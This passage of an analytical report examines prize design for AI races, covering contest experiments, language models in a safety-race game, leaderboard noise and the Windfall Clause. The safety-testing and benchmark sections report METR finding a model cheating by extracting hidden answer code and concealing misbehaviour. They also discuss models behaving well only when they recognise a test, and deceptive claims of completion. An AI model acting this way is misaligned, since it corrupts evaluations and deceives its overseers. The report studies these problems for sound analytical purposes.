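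Some people like winning for its own sake. In Sheremeta's experiment, more than 40 percent of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, as did almost 60 percent of Cason and colleagues' students. The 15 students who competed hardest for the worthless prize also put in about 9 points more effort than the others under each of the three rules.

Risk attitudes do not explain the excess, because most of the students were risk-averse and risk-averse students made less effort. The difference was 5.7 points in the lottery, 3.7 when the better performer won, and 3.2 under sharing.

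The desire to win matters for prize design because a sponsor can't divide the enjoyment of coming first. Suppose two developers in the ratio contest compete for a prize of 100, and each values coming first at an extra 30. Under winner-take-all, each spends (100 + 30)/4 = 32.5. If the sponsor splits the money equally, each still spends 30/4 = 7.5 to come first. The experiments don't measure how strong this motive is in a company, but a founder who wants to be first might keep racing even with no financial reason to.

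Overspending also grows with the number of competitors. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, spending exceeded the equilibrium level by 30 percent with two competitors, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Given the equilibrium totals, this means that two competitors together spent about 65 percent of the prize, four spent 121 percent and nine spent 293 percent. In theory, the total should never exceed the prize.

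### One prize or several

In theory, a single prize produces the most effort in the ratio contest, while several prizes can produce more if the test is exact and costs are convex. Experiments mostly support this. Sheremeta's *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests* compared one grand prize with equal prizes, unequal prizes and a contest split into two smaller ones, and found that the grand prize produced the most effort. In contests where the highest effort always wins, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2003) and Müller and Schotter (2010) found that several prizes produced more effort than one. In Freeman and Gelber's (2010) maze-solving experiment, several prizes also led to better total performance than winner-take-all.

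More prizes can also reduce overspending. *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes* varied the number of players and prizes in contests where the highest bidders always win. Overspending disappeared when there were enough prizes relative to players.

One experiment contradicts the finding that people work harder for a chance than for a share. In *Resource allocation contests*, Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013) compared a single prize, several prizes and proportional sharing in contests where risk-neutral players should spend the same amount. Participants spent least when there was a single prize. Their attitudes to losses predicted their behaviour with one prize or several, but not under sharing, where Shupp and colleagues note that losses were unlikely. Fear of losing the stake may therefore lower effort in a winner-take-all contest while the desire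 to win raises it. Cason and colleagues report that most comparable experiments find more effort in winner-take-all lotteries than under sharing, so the evidence favours their result overall, but it doesn't seem to hold in every case.

Sharing can also increase total effort by changing who takes part. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which people of different ability chose whether to enter. Proportional sharing attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than winner-take-all, because it discouraged weaker competitors less. The 2020 experiment used evenly matched pairs who could not stay out. A sponsor who hopes to slow a race by sharing the prize should therefore consider whether sharing would attract developers who would otherwise stay out.

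### People in a race between safe and unsafe steps

Competitors who are behind have a reason to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarises earlier tournament experiments. People in them often took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all, though the effect varied with gender, earlier results and the details of the contest.

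Their own experiment made the gamble a choice about safety. Pairs of people recruited online played the part of rival technology companies under these rules:

- In each round, both players choose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps.
- Each gets 1 point for the round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds, and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.
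- The player with more steps wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.
- A winner or tied player may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of that player's moves that were unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers kept their few points and could not suffer a setback.

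These rules strongly reward small leads. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and the maximum risk is 60 percent. Two players who are always safe get 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright, with an expected payoff of 103. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a player who stays safe gets 5.4, while one who is also always unsafe can expect 27.2. Copying an unsafe rival earns more than staying safe throughout, and still earns slightly more when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

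The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

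The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose unsafe moves 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that accounted for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk.

After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns. They fitted several regressions, each predicting whether a player's next move would be unsafe. In the table, a positive coefficient means that unsafe moves became more likely, and † marks significance at the 5 percent level. Where an exploratory column gives two values, the first is from the model without the player's first move as a predictor, and the second is from the model with it.

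| Predictor | Exploratory, simple | Exploratory, with interactions | Preregistered mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.86†, 0.83† | 0.64†, 0.61† | 0.28 |
| Each step of lead over the rival | 0.11, 0.07 | −0.24, −0.30† | −0.29 |
| Own last move was unsafe | 0.02, 0.01 | −0.17, −0.19 | −0.62† |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.21 | 0.22 | not included |

The rival's last move has the clearest link with unsafe play. A coefficient of 0.61 multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. A coefficient of 0.86 would raise it to 70 percent. The link is significant in every exploratory model that includes the rival's last move, but only marginal in the preregistered model (p = 0.057). The preregistered model gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, which may absorb part of the effect if the two players copy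 each other.

The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, has weaker support. It is significant in only one model (p = 0.048), where the coefficient of −0.30 per step of lead applies only after both players have made a safe move. Adding the interaction terms gives an effect per step of −0.08 after only the rival was unsafe, +0.17 after only the player was unsafe, and +0.21 after both were. By these estimates, the effect reverses after a player's own unsafe move, and players who are ahead are slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

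An unsafe first move is a significant predictor (0.29) only in a model that leaves out the later history of the race. The models explain little of the variation in people's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on everything before it, so the coefficients do not show that one player's unsafe move causes the other's.

The setback in this game harms only the player who took the risk. We therefore can't use the game to learn how people behave when their unsafe choices endanger everyone, as they do in most of the race models.

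### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with seven language models and compared 420 records of their play, 60 from each model, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

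The next table shows the percentage of unsafe moves at each maximum risk, for people (from the second round) and for five of the models (over the whole race).

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

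The Gemini models responded to risk more strongly than people did, while GPT-5-nano hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, choosing unsafe moves almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. An evolutionary model of the game, at its main settings, predicts 99, 98 and 2 percent unsafe moves at the three risk levels.

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same overall rate as people, at 54 percent, but its choices followed the rival's last move much less closely. A statistical procedure sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A simulation that replaced people with copies of a single model would therefore miss most of the variety in human play, even if it matched the average.

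Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised the models' rate of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). The two results aren't directly comparable, because the description is an instruction given to the model before every move, while the human measure is of a trait.

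The study also included 180 races with three to five players, using the two GPT models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. For GPT-5-nano, the rate was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Adding players also changed the points for each round and the length of the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

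It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. They describe all their findings as exploratory.

### Sharing the prize in the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but kept the same prize rule in every group, so their experiment does not show that sharing the prize makes people safer. Cason and colleagues varied how the prize was divided, but their students chose only how much effort to make and had no separate choice about safety. An experiment testing whether sharing makes people safer would need to vary the division rule and let participants choose how safely to act.

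The race game could be adapted for this by dividing the 100 points between the players in proportion to their steps. The table shows a player's expected payoff when it makes one unsafe move in a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe. Without that move, the player gets 59 under either rule.

| Maximum risk | One unsafe move, leader takes all | One unsafe move, proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|
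| 10% | 109.2 | 61.1 |
| 60% | 103.0 | 57.6 |
| 90% | 99.4 | 55.6 |

Under the original rule, a single unsafe move is very profitable at every risk level because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Under sharing, the same lead is worth only 1.4 points of the prize, so the move is still profitable when the maximum risk is 10 percent but not when it is 60 or 90 percent.

The experimenter would also have to change the present rule that only winners and tied players can suffer a setback. Otherwise, with a shared prize, a player who stayed just behind an unsafe rival could collect almost half the prize without any risk. If the setback applied to both players, always staying safe against a rival that is always unsafe would be worth 45.4, compared with 27.2 for matching the rival at a maximum risk of 60 percent.

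These figures assume that players care only about their average winnings. Real players might respond less, because some pay to win even when the prize is worth nothing, and in Cason and colleagues' experiment, sharing reduced effort by only about half as much as predicted.

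## Evidence from AI leaderboards and prize competitions

Outsiders have to estimate the noise in a public ranking of AI models from the results, because nobody sets it as Cason and colleagues did in their experiment. Some of this noise behaves like the independent noise in contest theory and shrinks as the test gets longer. But a broken test question, or a developer's choice of which scores to publish, can distort the ranking in the same way every time the sponsor repeats the test.

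### Turning votes into ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the ratings as Bradley-Terry coefficients. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

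This is the ratio contest with strength in place of effort. Ratings are usually on a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the strength, so the same chance is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

Contest theory predicts winners from efforts, whereas Arena uses millions of recorded votes to estimate the strengths that best explain who won. The votes don't record what any developer spent, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how strongly effort raises the odds of winning.

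In a copy of Arena's text ranking from autumn 2026, Google's two best models had ratings of 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5. Meta's best had 1511 ± 6 and Anthropic's best had 1507 ± 6. How likely is it that Meta and Anthropic are in the wrong order? If the margins are 95 percent intervals, each is 1.96 standard errors wide on either side, so a margin of 6 means a standard error of 3.1. The standard error of the lead is then

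√(3.1² + 3.1²) = 4.3

Meta's lead of 4 points is 0.92 standard errors, which implies an 18 percent chance that Anthropic's model is actually better. This assumes that the two errors are normally distributed and independent, and that we know nothing else about the models.

| Pair | Lead | Standard error of the lead | Chance the order is wrong | Votes the leader would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's best and second best | 4 | 5.7 | 24% | 50.6% |
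| Meta's best and Anthropic's best | 4 | 4.3 | 18% | 50.6% |
| Google's best and Meta's best | 15 | 5.9 | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Sampling error leaves Google's first place among developers fairly secure but second place doubtful. Arena also publishes a rank spread, the range of ranks a model could hold based on all the models' confidence intervals. It runs from 1 to 8 for Meta's best model and from 3 to 10 for Anthropic's.

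The leads in the table are tiny in practical terms, because voters are almost evenly split between the models. If a sponsor divided 100 among the three developers in proportion to the strengths of their best models, Google would get 35.5, Meta 32.6 and Anthropic 31.9. This division is not arbitrary, because strengths, unlike ratings, have a natural zero. Prizes of 60, 30 and 10 for first, second and third place would give Meta 20 more than Anthropic for a lead that has an 18 percent chance of being due to noise.

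To cut that chance to 5 percent, both models would need margins of about 3.4. Models in the table have margins of 3 or 4 once they have roughly 60,000 to 90,000 votes, but these two had 12,696 and 15,793. Developers may well release newer models before these two get that many votes.

More votes would not remove a bias that voters share. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two such biases, which Arena found in May 2026 in votes from chats it had converted into comparisons partway through. Users favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. Arena now estimates both effects within the Bradley-Terry fit and removes them. It also adjusts the main ranking for answer style. Anthropic's best model was 4 points behind Meta's in a copy of the ranking with the style adjustment and 15 points ahead in a copy without it. The copies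 have different dates, so new votes may explain part of the change.

The fit also needs a chain of shared opponents connecting every pair of models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Old models then have few or no votes against new ones, so comparisons between them are less reliable.

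### Broken questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model's code change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 percent). The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a specific function name.

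If those 82 problems are impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent on the whole set. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so a better model had little room to score higher.

But models can solve some "impossible" problems if they have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning used memorized information from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. OpenAI also tested models from Anthropic and Google, and both could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

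When only some models can answer a question from memory, the developers that happened to train on it gain an advantage, and re-running the test would repeat that advantage. A broken question that every model fails doesn't change the ranking.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249.

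Some of these flaws make the benchmark easier, because some tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which publishes its own model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

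OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, since its models compete on them. The Verified audit is easier to trust because it includes worked examples, which anyone can compare with the public problems.

### The same model under different rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Models play the games through a harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

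Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with those two settings.

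ARC Prize uses the harnesses to answer different questions. The Standard harness compares developers on the same minimal terms, while the Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A sponsor could reasonably reward either, but it would be a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other, as much of the press did at Astra's launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness.

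Astra beats Sol under either harness, so a winner-take-all prize would go to the same model. Proportional sharing is more sensitive. With Standard scores of 62.7 and 7.8, Astra would get 89 of every 100. If we use 99.9 and 38.3 instead, it would get 72. (This is only a rough comparison, because Sol's 38.3 is for the public games and Astra's score is for a semi-private set.)

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was estimating Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depends mainly on how METR scores the attempts in which Sol cheated.

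| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Sampling error alone is large in such estimates. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. For Sol, the choice of scoring rule can also change the estimate by a factor of about 24. A rival with a horizon of 20 hours would rank above Sol under METR's usual method and below it under the other two.

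METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of this problem may come from the harness. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Publishing only the best score

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish the best. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, combined records of about two million votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google had tested ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories had tested none. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

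If all the versions are equally good, the gain is entirely luck and is proportional to the standard error of a single score. On average, the best of 2 scores is too high by 0.56 standard errors, the best of 10 by 1.54, the best of 27 by about 2.0, and the best of 50 by 2.25.

Singh and colleagues entered one of Cohere's models on a leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. With 27 copies and the same margins, the highest rating would be about 21 points above the model's true rating on average.

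Arena correctly replied that the two intervals overlap. Identical models would differ by 17 points or more about 27 percent of the time. A prize based on rank would still have paid the two copies different amounts. An earlier section showed that a duplicate entry helps when its noise is drawn independently, as it was here.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce a similar gain. Models with 3,500 to 4,300 votes in Arena's table mostly have margins of error of 9 or 10 points, and a margin of 10 means a standard error of about 5.1. If 50 versions were equally good,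 the highest score would on average be about 2.25 standard errors above their true score, or 11.5 points.

A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a standard deviation of about 27 points in their scores, far more than sampling error at that number of votes. The versions would have to differ in quality, or at least in how much voters like them. Most of the gain would then come from finding a better model, which Arena regards as a good use of its service. Singh and colleagues' other experiment fits this reading better, though only loosely. In that experiment, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059.

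Picking the version that voters like best doesn't harm customers if they can buy that version. But Willison recalls that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released, so customers couldn't buy it.

The lucky part of the gain shrinks as new votes come in. If a score starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 27,000 unbiased votes reduce the error to about 1 point. But the error is largest just after release, so it could decide a prize with a fixed closing date. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. A prize sponsor could count only votes cast after the release.

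Frequent testing also gives developers training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

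Singh and colleagues believe that only certain developers knew about private testing, while Arena says that it published the policy in March 2024 and that anyone could test privately, subject to capacity.

### Noise in safety tests

A sponsor who ranks developers by safety can face all of these errors. Different safety tests may also measure different things. METR counted cheating on programming tasks. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion in sessions with real users. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other even if both tests are accurate.

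Suppose a developer's score on each of two tests is the sum of its overall safety and a part specific to that test, and that the two parts vary equally between developers. If scores are normally distributed, each test ranks a random pair of developers correctly by overall safety 75 percent of the time, and the two tests rank one pair in three differently. Averaging the two scores raises the accuracy only to 80 percent and requires twice as much testing.

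Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. In a hypothetical contest, developer A's system misbehaves on 2 percent of real tasks and developer B's on 1 percent. Both systems always behave well when they recognise a test, but A's recognises tests 80 percent of the time and B's 20 percent. The test then records misbehaviour in 0.4 percent of A's runs and 0.8 percent of B's. A wins the safety prize even though its system misbehaves twice as often on real tasks, and a larger sample would make the sponsor more confident in that wrong result.

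METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It would worry more about future models that showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. METR also approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. A prize that penalised developers for bad intentions found in their models' reasoning might encourage that kind of training.

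A more ordinary problem is that tests can rank developers wrongly when failures are rare. Suppose A's system fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, B's fails twice in 1,000, and the sponsor runs each system 500 times. A's system has no failures in 61 percent of tests, and B's has none in 37 percent. The sponsor sees more failures from A, the safer developer, 18 percent of the time, and the same number from both 35 percent of the time. If the sponsor breaks ties with a coin toss, the safer developer loses 36 percent of the time.

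How large would the test have to be for the safer developer to win 95 percent of the time? With failure rates p and q and n runs of each system, the difference between the measured rates has a variance of about (p + q)/n when both rates are small. The true difference has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, so

n = 1.645² × (0.001 + 0.002) / 0.001² ≈ 8,100

For comparison, if the systems failed 10 and 20 percent of the time, about 70 runs of each would be enough. (That calculation needs the full variance, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), because the rates are no longer small.)

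A pass mark for rare failures can require even more test runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Searching for failures deliberately takes fewer attempts, but the result depends on the searchers' skill and no longer estimates how often failures happen in ordinary use.

### How programmers respond to rivals and rankings

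Prize competitions involve larger groups than laboratory experiments, and the entrants do real technical work. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors reduced everyone's incentive to make an effort but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more when the problem was well understood. Adding competitors improved the overall result when it was unclear which approach would work, because the extra attempts then mattered more.

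*Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it uses contests with random assignment, so contestants did not choose how much competition they faced. Among 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests, most did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Frontier AI developers may resemble the skilled minority more than the average entrant. If so, the average across all entrants would be the wrong guide to their behaviour.

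Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, asked whether a public leaderboard encourages entrants or discourages them, for example because some see that they are far behind. They fitted a model of contestants' decisions to data from Kaggle, the site for prediction contests, and ran student competitions with and without a leaderboard. On average, the leaderboard improved the outcome.

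Kaggle partly guards against lucky scores by usually calculating the public leaderboard from one part of the hidden data and awarding the prizes on another. An entrant who makes many submissions and picks the one with the luckiest public score gains little from that luck in the final ranking.

In the Kaggle data from Qiu and colleagues' study of creative and mechanistic work, experts scored roughly 4 percent higher than non-experts on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, which suggests that rankings carried information about ability despite their noise. But those contests took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they do not show whether rankings stay informative when AI tools do the routine work.

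None of these studies randomly assigned different prize splits to similar contests. They show how programmers react to rivals and feedback, but are only indirect evidence on whether dividing the prize more equally would slow programmers down.

### Two competitions and their prizes

ARC Prize 2025 offered a $700,000 grand prize for scoring 85 percent on an earlier set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, within a limit on computing power. No team reached the threshold. The organisers also guaranteed $50,000 for the top scores, whatever their level, and further money for research papers. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. Its scoring rewarded accuracy and speed as well as the number of flaws.

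| Competition | Payments by rank | Part of the ranked prizes |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2025, top scores | $25,000, $10,000 and three of $5,000 | 50/20/10/10/10 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, final | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | 47/35/18 |

The earlier formula for several prizes suggests that DARPA's split might reduce effort by 14 percent compared with winner-take-all, assuming seven identical finalists in the ratio contest. The reduction is small because, with seven teams, even third place is worth competing for.

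DARPA had also paid each of the seven finalists $2 million for reaching the final. These equal awards totaled $14 million, compared with $8.5 million for the ranked prizes in the final. The equal awards gave teams a reason to qualify but did not depend on how they placed in the final. They also gave teams money to keep working, which matters to small teams, but the models in this literature mostly leave this out.

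ARC Prize took the opposite approach and reserved most of its prize money for reaching a threshold score. The threshold was so high that most entrants in 2025 were probably competing for publicity and the much smaller fund for top scores. The two competitions also differed far too much in their tasks, budgets and entrants for a comparison of their results to show the effect of how each divided its prize money.

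### From leaderboard rank to market reward

For a frontier developer, even DARPA's $4 million prize would be small compared with revenue from customers. We can't infer market shares from leaderboard ratings, because buyers also consider cost. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first on Arena's (2026) list for 22 November, with a rating of 1527 and a median cost of 5 cents per task. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has a rating of 1481 and costs about 1 cent. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters would prefer Gemini's answer to MiMo's 57 percent of the time. Many buyers would accept slightly worse answers at about a fifth of the cost.

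Comparing developers' ranks with their revenues would not show how decisive the market is either, because a better model and a larger budget each raise both. There are only a few frontier developers, and they do not publish their effort in a form that outsiders could use in a contest success function. The market's decisiveness is therefore unknown, although it strongly affects the results of most of the race models.

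Researchers could estimate how much rank is worth to developers by studying changes in rank that have nothing to do with the models. In October 2026, Arena redefined one of the scores in its ranking of AI agents, and many models changed rank although their developers had changed nothing. A researcher with sales data could check whether customers switched models in response and, if so, how many. This would give a first estimate of the value of a place in that ranking, but it would not measure safety effort, which neither the votes nor the sales data record.

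## Pledges, shared ownership and other ways to share the winnings

A prize sponsor can split its money however it likes, but a market has no sponsor, so losing developers will get part of its rewards only if the developers arrange it or a government makes them. Developers could promise money in advance, own parts of one another, or share technology. Each can lower enmity, the part of the winner's reward that losers do not share.

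### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI developer promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The main aims are to spread the benefits of AI and to help people who lose their jobs, not to slow a race. The donation depends on the developer's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). The table gives the paper's illustrative rates. Its middle column assumes a world economy of $100 trillion.

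| Profit as a part of gross world product | Annual profit | Donation from each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1 cent |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20 cents |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50 cents |

A developer whose profits equalled 2 percent of gross world product would give away about 10 percent of them. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached the third row of the table.

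Signing early is cheap because such profits are so unlikely. *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier conference paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), gives the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. The paper puts the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, using a discount rate of 10 percent. (Discounting a permanent payment from 2060 at that rate gives closer to $1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about $414 million that year alone. The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interests and courts judge a commitment by its likely cost when the company made it.

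AABoyles (2020) posted the question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* on a forecasting site, with a deadline of 2025. It resolved "No", and there is no sign that any developer has signed one since.

Under a related arrangement, OpenAI once promised Microsoft part of its future profits, up to 100 times Microsoft's initial investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to a new structure with ordinary shares and no cap, in which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the stock. The Foundation's stake resembles a pledge to give about a quarter of all shareholder payouts to a nonprofit, starting with the first dollar.

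### What a donation is worth to a rival

The Windfall Clause sends money to good causes, so losing developers benefit only as far as they value those causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which cutting safety raises a developer's score. The winner donates a part t of the prize. A developer values the whole prize at 1 if it keeps it, at 1 − e if a rival keeps it, and at 1 − d if it goes to the chosen causes. If the winner's safety is s, the payoffs are

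winner's payoff = s × [(1 − t) + t × (1 − d)]

loser's payoff = s × [(1 − t) × (1 − e) + t × (1 − d)]

Enmity is the gap between these payoffs, divided by the winner's payoff:

new enmity = e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d)

The leader's safety is its lead divided by this new enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If developers place no value on the donations, d is 1 and enmity stays at e however much the winner gives away, so the pledge makes developers poorer without making any of them safer.

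Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, e is 1, and developers value a donation of 100 as much as keeping 60 for themselves, so d is 0.4.

| Part donated | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader more than doubles its payoff by giving away 80 percent of the prize, because it otherwise faces a 70 percent chance of disaster. Giving away 10 percent hardly helps. The illustrative rates would take 10 percent from a company earning 2 percent of gross world product, and always less than half of any company's profits. To stop a race in this model, a clause would have to take a much larger share than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

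The value of d depends on how much developers value the donations. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. A developer that fully meant this would have a low d, but it would also care less about which company succeeded, so there would be less enmity to remove. For an investor who wants only a financial return, d is close to 1.

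### Who would sign, and who would want to leave

Bova and colleagues first consider developers that sign before they know anyone's capability. If they pledge the whole prize, enmity disappears, everyone is fully safe, and each developer gets 1 − d. They gain by signing if this is more than they would expect without the clause, which for n developers is

average safety × [1/n + (n − 1)/n × (1 − e)]

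The table shows this for several races. As before, μ is the range of possible capabilities, so a small μ means a close race.

| Developers, μ and e | Chance of disaster without the clause | Least value a developer must place on a donation of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 developers, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 23% | 58 |
| 2 developers, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 42% | 44 |
| 2 developers, μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 17 |
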